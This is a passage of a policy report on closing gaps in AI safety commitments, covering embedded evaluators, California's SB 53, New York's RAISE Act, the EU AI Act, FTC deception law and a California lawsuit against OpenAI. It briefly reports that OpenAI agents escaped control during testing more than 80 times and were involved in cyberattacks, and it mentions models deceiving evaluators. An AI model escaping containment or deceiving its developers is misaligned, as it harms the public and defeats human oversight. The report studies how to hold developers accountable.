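OpenAI's assessors get valuable material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training. But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

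That omission affects the delivery gap directly. Apollo may find out whether OpenAI's models are trying to deceive it, which matters a great deal for risk, but it won't learn whether OpenAI applied the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires. Yet OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. If such pilots are enough for the accord, a company could satisfy the third layer without outside checks on most of its controls.

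The main dispute has been over who controls publication. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

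The fear is reasonable, since the details that show how dangerous a model is can also show how to build one. METR's terms at Anthropic handle this fairly well, because a reader at least learns when METR thinks a redaction matters. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter, because Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

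Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work and already runs a business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits with their own funding avoid part of this problem, but they still need the company's permission to return.

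An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan wrote in 2013 that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then cut their pollution.

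AI audits can't copy this design exactly because there are few qualified evaluators to assign at random, and judgments about deception are harder to repeat than smoke measurements. But even without a settled science of AI risk, developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, and a second team could recheck a sample of the first team's work.

### What the laws require

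A law can make developers publish a framework, meet a minimum standard, undergo an audit or pay a penalty. These measures close different parts of the gap. Requiring a company to follow the framework it wrote makes its own promises enforceable, while a common minimum standard applies whatever the company has promised.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mostly belongs to the first group. A large developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use, but the developer sets its own rules for each. The law also protects whistleblowers, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

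SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that breaks a commitment in its framework may also break the law. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

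A company can avoid enforcement of a promise under SB 53 in three ways. It can word the promise so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach. It can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Or it can make the promise in a document other than the framework the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a separate framework for legal requirements, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may not be enforceable.

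The law could discourage ambitious promises. A developer that commits to stop training when a test fails faces a fine if it carries on, while one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures" probably doesn't. A minimum standard would remove much of this disadvantage because both developers would have to meet it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a shared minimum standard. The 2026 amendments replaced the ban with duties much like California's. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets higher fines for repeated violations.

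The EU AI Act goes further towards a minimum standard. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" on the European market to test the models, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties apply regardless of what a company has promised, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

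The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only two companies listed manipulation in METR's comparison of voluntary frameworks, so the code narrows that gap in coverage. It also calls for outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

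Under the code, a company may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the company writes and justifies the criteria. The law therefore sets common minimum requirements for process and largely lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can reject a poor justification, and if it did so consistently, it would gradually create a stricter minimum. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

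| Law | What developers must publish | Minimum standard for safety | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | None beyond the company's own framework | The company describes how it uses outsiders, if at all | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | None beyond the company's own framework | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
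| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed | A general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The size of the fine affects whether a company obeys. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could save $10 million by skipping a required safeguard. California's fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the company would come out ahead even if the state always caught it. The EU's largest fine would be $1.5 billion, so about a 1 in 150 chance of paying it would cancel the saving. Lawsuits, lost customers and angry staff also discourage violations in both places, so a law with a small fine can still be useful.

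Incident reporting has a different weakness. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody may go unreported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Assessors need reports of such near misses to estimate the chance of a worse event.

### Using deception law against broken promises

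A company can face legal action in the United States over a false safety promise even without an AI-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Cato Institute analysts suggest that this could give the White House accord some force, because companies made their promises publicly. The FTC has already opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

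Deception law is an imperfect tool for enforcing safety promises. The FTC would have to show that a statement about testing or containment mattered to people who bought the product, which is harder than showing that a price was false. It would also struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" steps. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine, though it can seek fines if the company later violates the order.

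Political control of the FTC also makes enforcement uncertain. The White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC actions as part of a wider effort to remove barriers to AI, according to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Duball reports that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

States have their own deception laws, and on 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta used his state's to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over these cyberattacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but missed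 or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

In California's second claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for unsafe testing even if it had never published a framework or made any other safety promise. The judgment would then set something like a minimum standard for all developers, but judges would define it case by case and after the harm.

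OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It told the Associated Press that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities could owe up to $400,000 together. If it counted a million misled users, they could owe up to $5 billion. The state also wants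 OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. A court order requiring those changes might reduce risk more than a fine.

OpenAI itself disclosed the 80 incidents, so the case could give other developers a reason to disclose less about theirs. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for concealment and some leniency for prompt disclosure, would weaken that incentive. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

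Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have brought a wider case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, all the corporate signatories of the White House accord except Nvidia. The groups want court orders, which could impose similar duties on all five companies at once. But each company can argue that its own conduct differed, and a ruling may take years.

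### Federal bills and international agreements

A federal law could cover every developer that offers models in the United States. Some legislators have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, Reuters reports. If Congress passed such a bill, auditors would examine even developers that never signed the accord, and a company couldn't end the audits by withdrawing its commitment. The bill would still need a standard to audit against, or the audits would only confirm that each company had followed its own rules.

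OpenAI made a related proposal in June. It favoured mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but didn't want regulators to decide whether companies could release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, wants an agency that can block a release. The difference matters most when a test finds a serious danger, because under OpenAI's proposal a developer could still release the model, though the result might embarrass it or help someone sue it.

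Neither version was close to becoming law in the autumn. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation, that Congress was at an impasse, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws. If it replaced them with a weaker national rule, the aggregation gap would grow, because developers would lose duties they now have and take on few new ones.

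International agreements close even less of the gap. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country decides how to apply it to private companies, and it has no capability thresholds for frontier models. Political statements such as the one from the Seoul summit address the relevant dangers but are not legally binding.

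National laws stop at the border, so if a developer abroad publishes the weights of a dangerous model, criminals can download them even in a strictly regulated country. A treaty could deal with this only if the main AI powers agreed on a minimum standard and each could check that the others were meeting it.

### Flexible self-regulation or binding rules

Cato's analysts make a good case for the flexible approach. AI changes quickly, and a detailed law could mandate a testing method that researchers soon find useless. Auditors who examine a company's process can find faults before anyone is hurt. If companies choose their own auditors, the government can't make licensing an obstacle for newcomers.

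They also identify weaknesses in this approach: a new developer might refuse to sign, and smaller companies have no say in standards that may later govern them. Nobody has specified which sanctions would follow a breach or who decides whether a control is "robust". Cato worries that this vagueness gives the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. A clear statute would limit that freedom, so businesses that fear arbitrary government have a reason to want binding rules.

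Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view. He told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the risks will fall only with robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. His strongest reason is that the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. A company that volunteers for an audit has probably already decided that the audit is worthwhile, but the most dangerous developer may decide against one.

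In the earlier invented example, five developers kept their promise to limit their yearly chance of an accident to 1%, and a sixth, which had made no promise, had a 5% chance. The chance of at least one accident was 9.7% a year. Perfect audits of the five would not change this, because they are already keeping their promises. A law that also held the sixth developer to 1% would reduce it to 5.9%. To reach a shared limit of 1%, the law would have to hold all six to about 0.17% each.

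The best argument against writing a numerical risk limit into law is that nobody can yet measure a developer's risk precisely enough. Legislators could instead require every developer above a certain level of capability to test for the same dangers, contain models during testing, report near misses and accept an auditor it didn't choose. Companies could decide how to meet these duties, and a regulator could tighten them as methods improved.

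Existing companies might benefit too. Anthropic warned investors that it could face unpredictable legal claims because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from its products. A minimum standard would give judges and developers a common idea of reasonable care, though it wouldn't protect a company from every lawsuit. Like any standard, it would burden smaller developers most, and it would hurt everybody if the first version required the wrong things.

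The table sets each mechanism against the four parts of the aggregation gap. It assumes that companies carry out the arrangement as described.

| Mechanism | Ambition gap | Coverage gap | Conditionality gap | Delivery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review of pledges against a shared total | Narrows if pledges get stricter | Becomes visible but stays open | Little effect | May widen if companies promise more than they do |
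| Pledges that take effect once rivals join | Narrows if the pledges are strict | Narrows only if uncovered developers sign | Narrows most | Little effect without checks |
| Voluntary common standards | Narrows where they are stricter than a company's own | Stays open for companies that don't join | Narrows among members | Narrows, because clear promises are easier to check |
| Joint slowdown | Narrows for automated research | Stays open for companies that refuse | Narrows among participants | Little effect without verification |
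| Joint plans for accidents | Narrows through less harm per accident | Narrows in the same way | Narrows in the same way | Narrows in the same way |
| White House accord | Little effect, with no limit on risk | Stays open for companies that didn't sign | Little effect | Narrows if auditors see enough |
| Embedded evaluators | Little direct effect | Stays open elsewhere | May narrow by showing which rivals are careful | Narrows if they also check compliance |
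| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Little effect, and may encourage weaker promises | Narrows for large developers | Little effect, since a framework can include exceptions | Narrows through penalties |
| EU AI Act and its code | Narrows if the Commission rejects weak criteria | Narrows for models on the European market | Narrows where the duties don't depend on rivals | Narrows through fines and outside evaluation |
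| Deception law | Little effect, and may encourage weaker promises | No effect | No effect | Narrows for specific public promises |
| Legal minimum with required audits and penalties | Closes if the minimum is strict enough | Closes only where the law applies | Closes down to the minimum | Narrows as far as auditors can verify |
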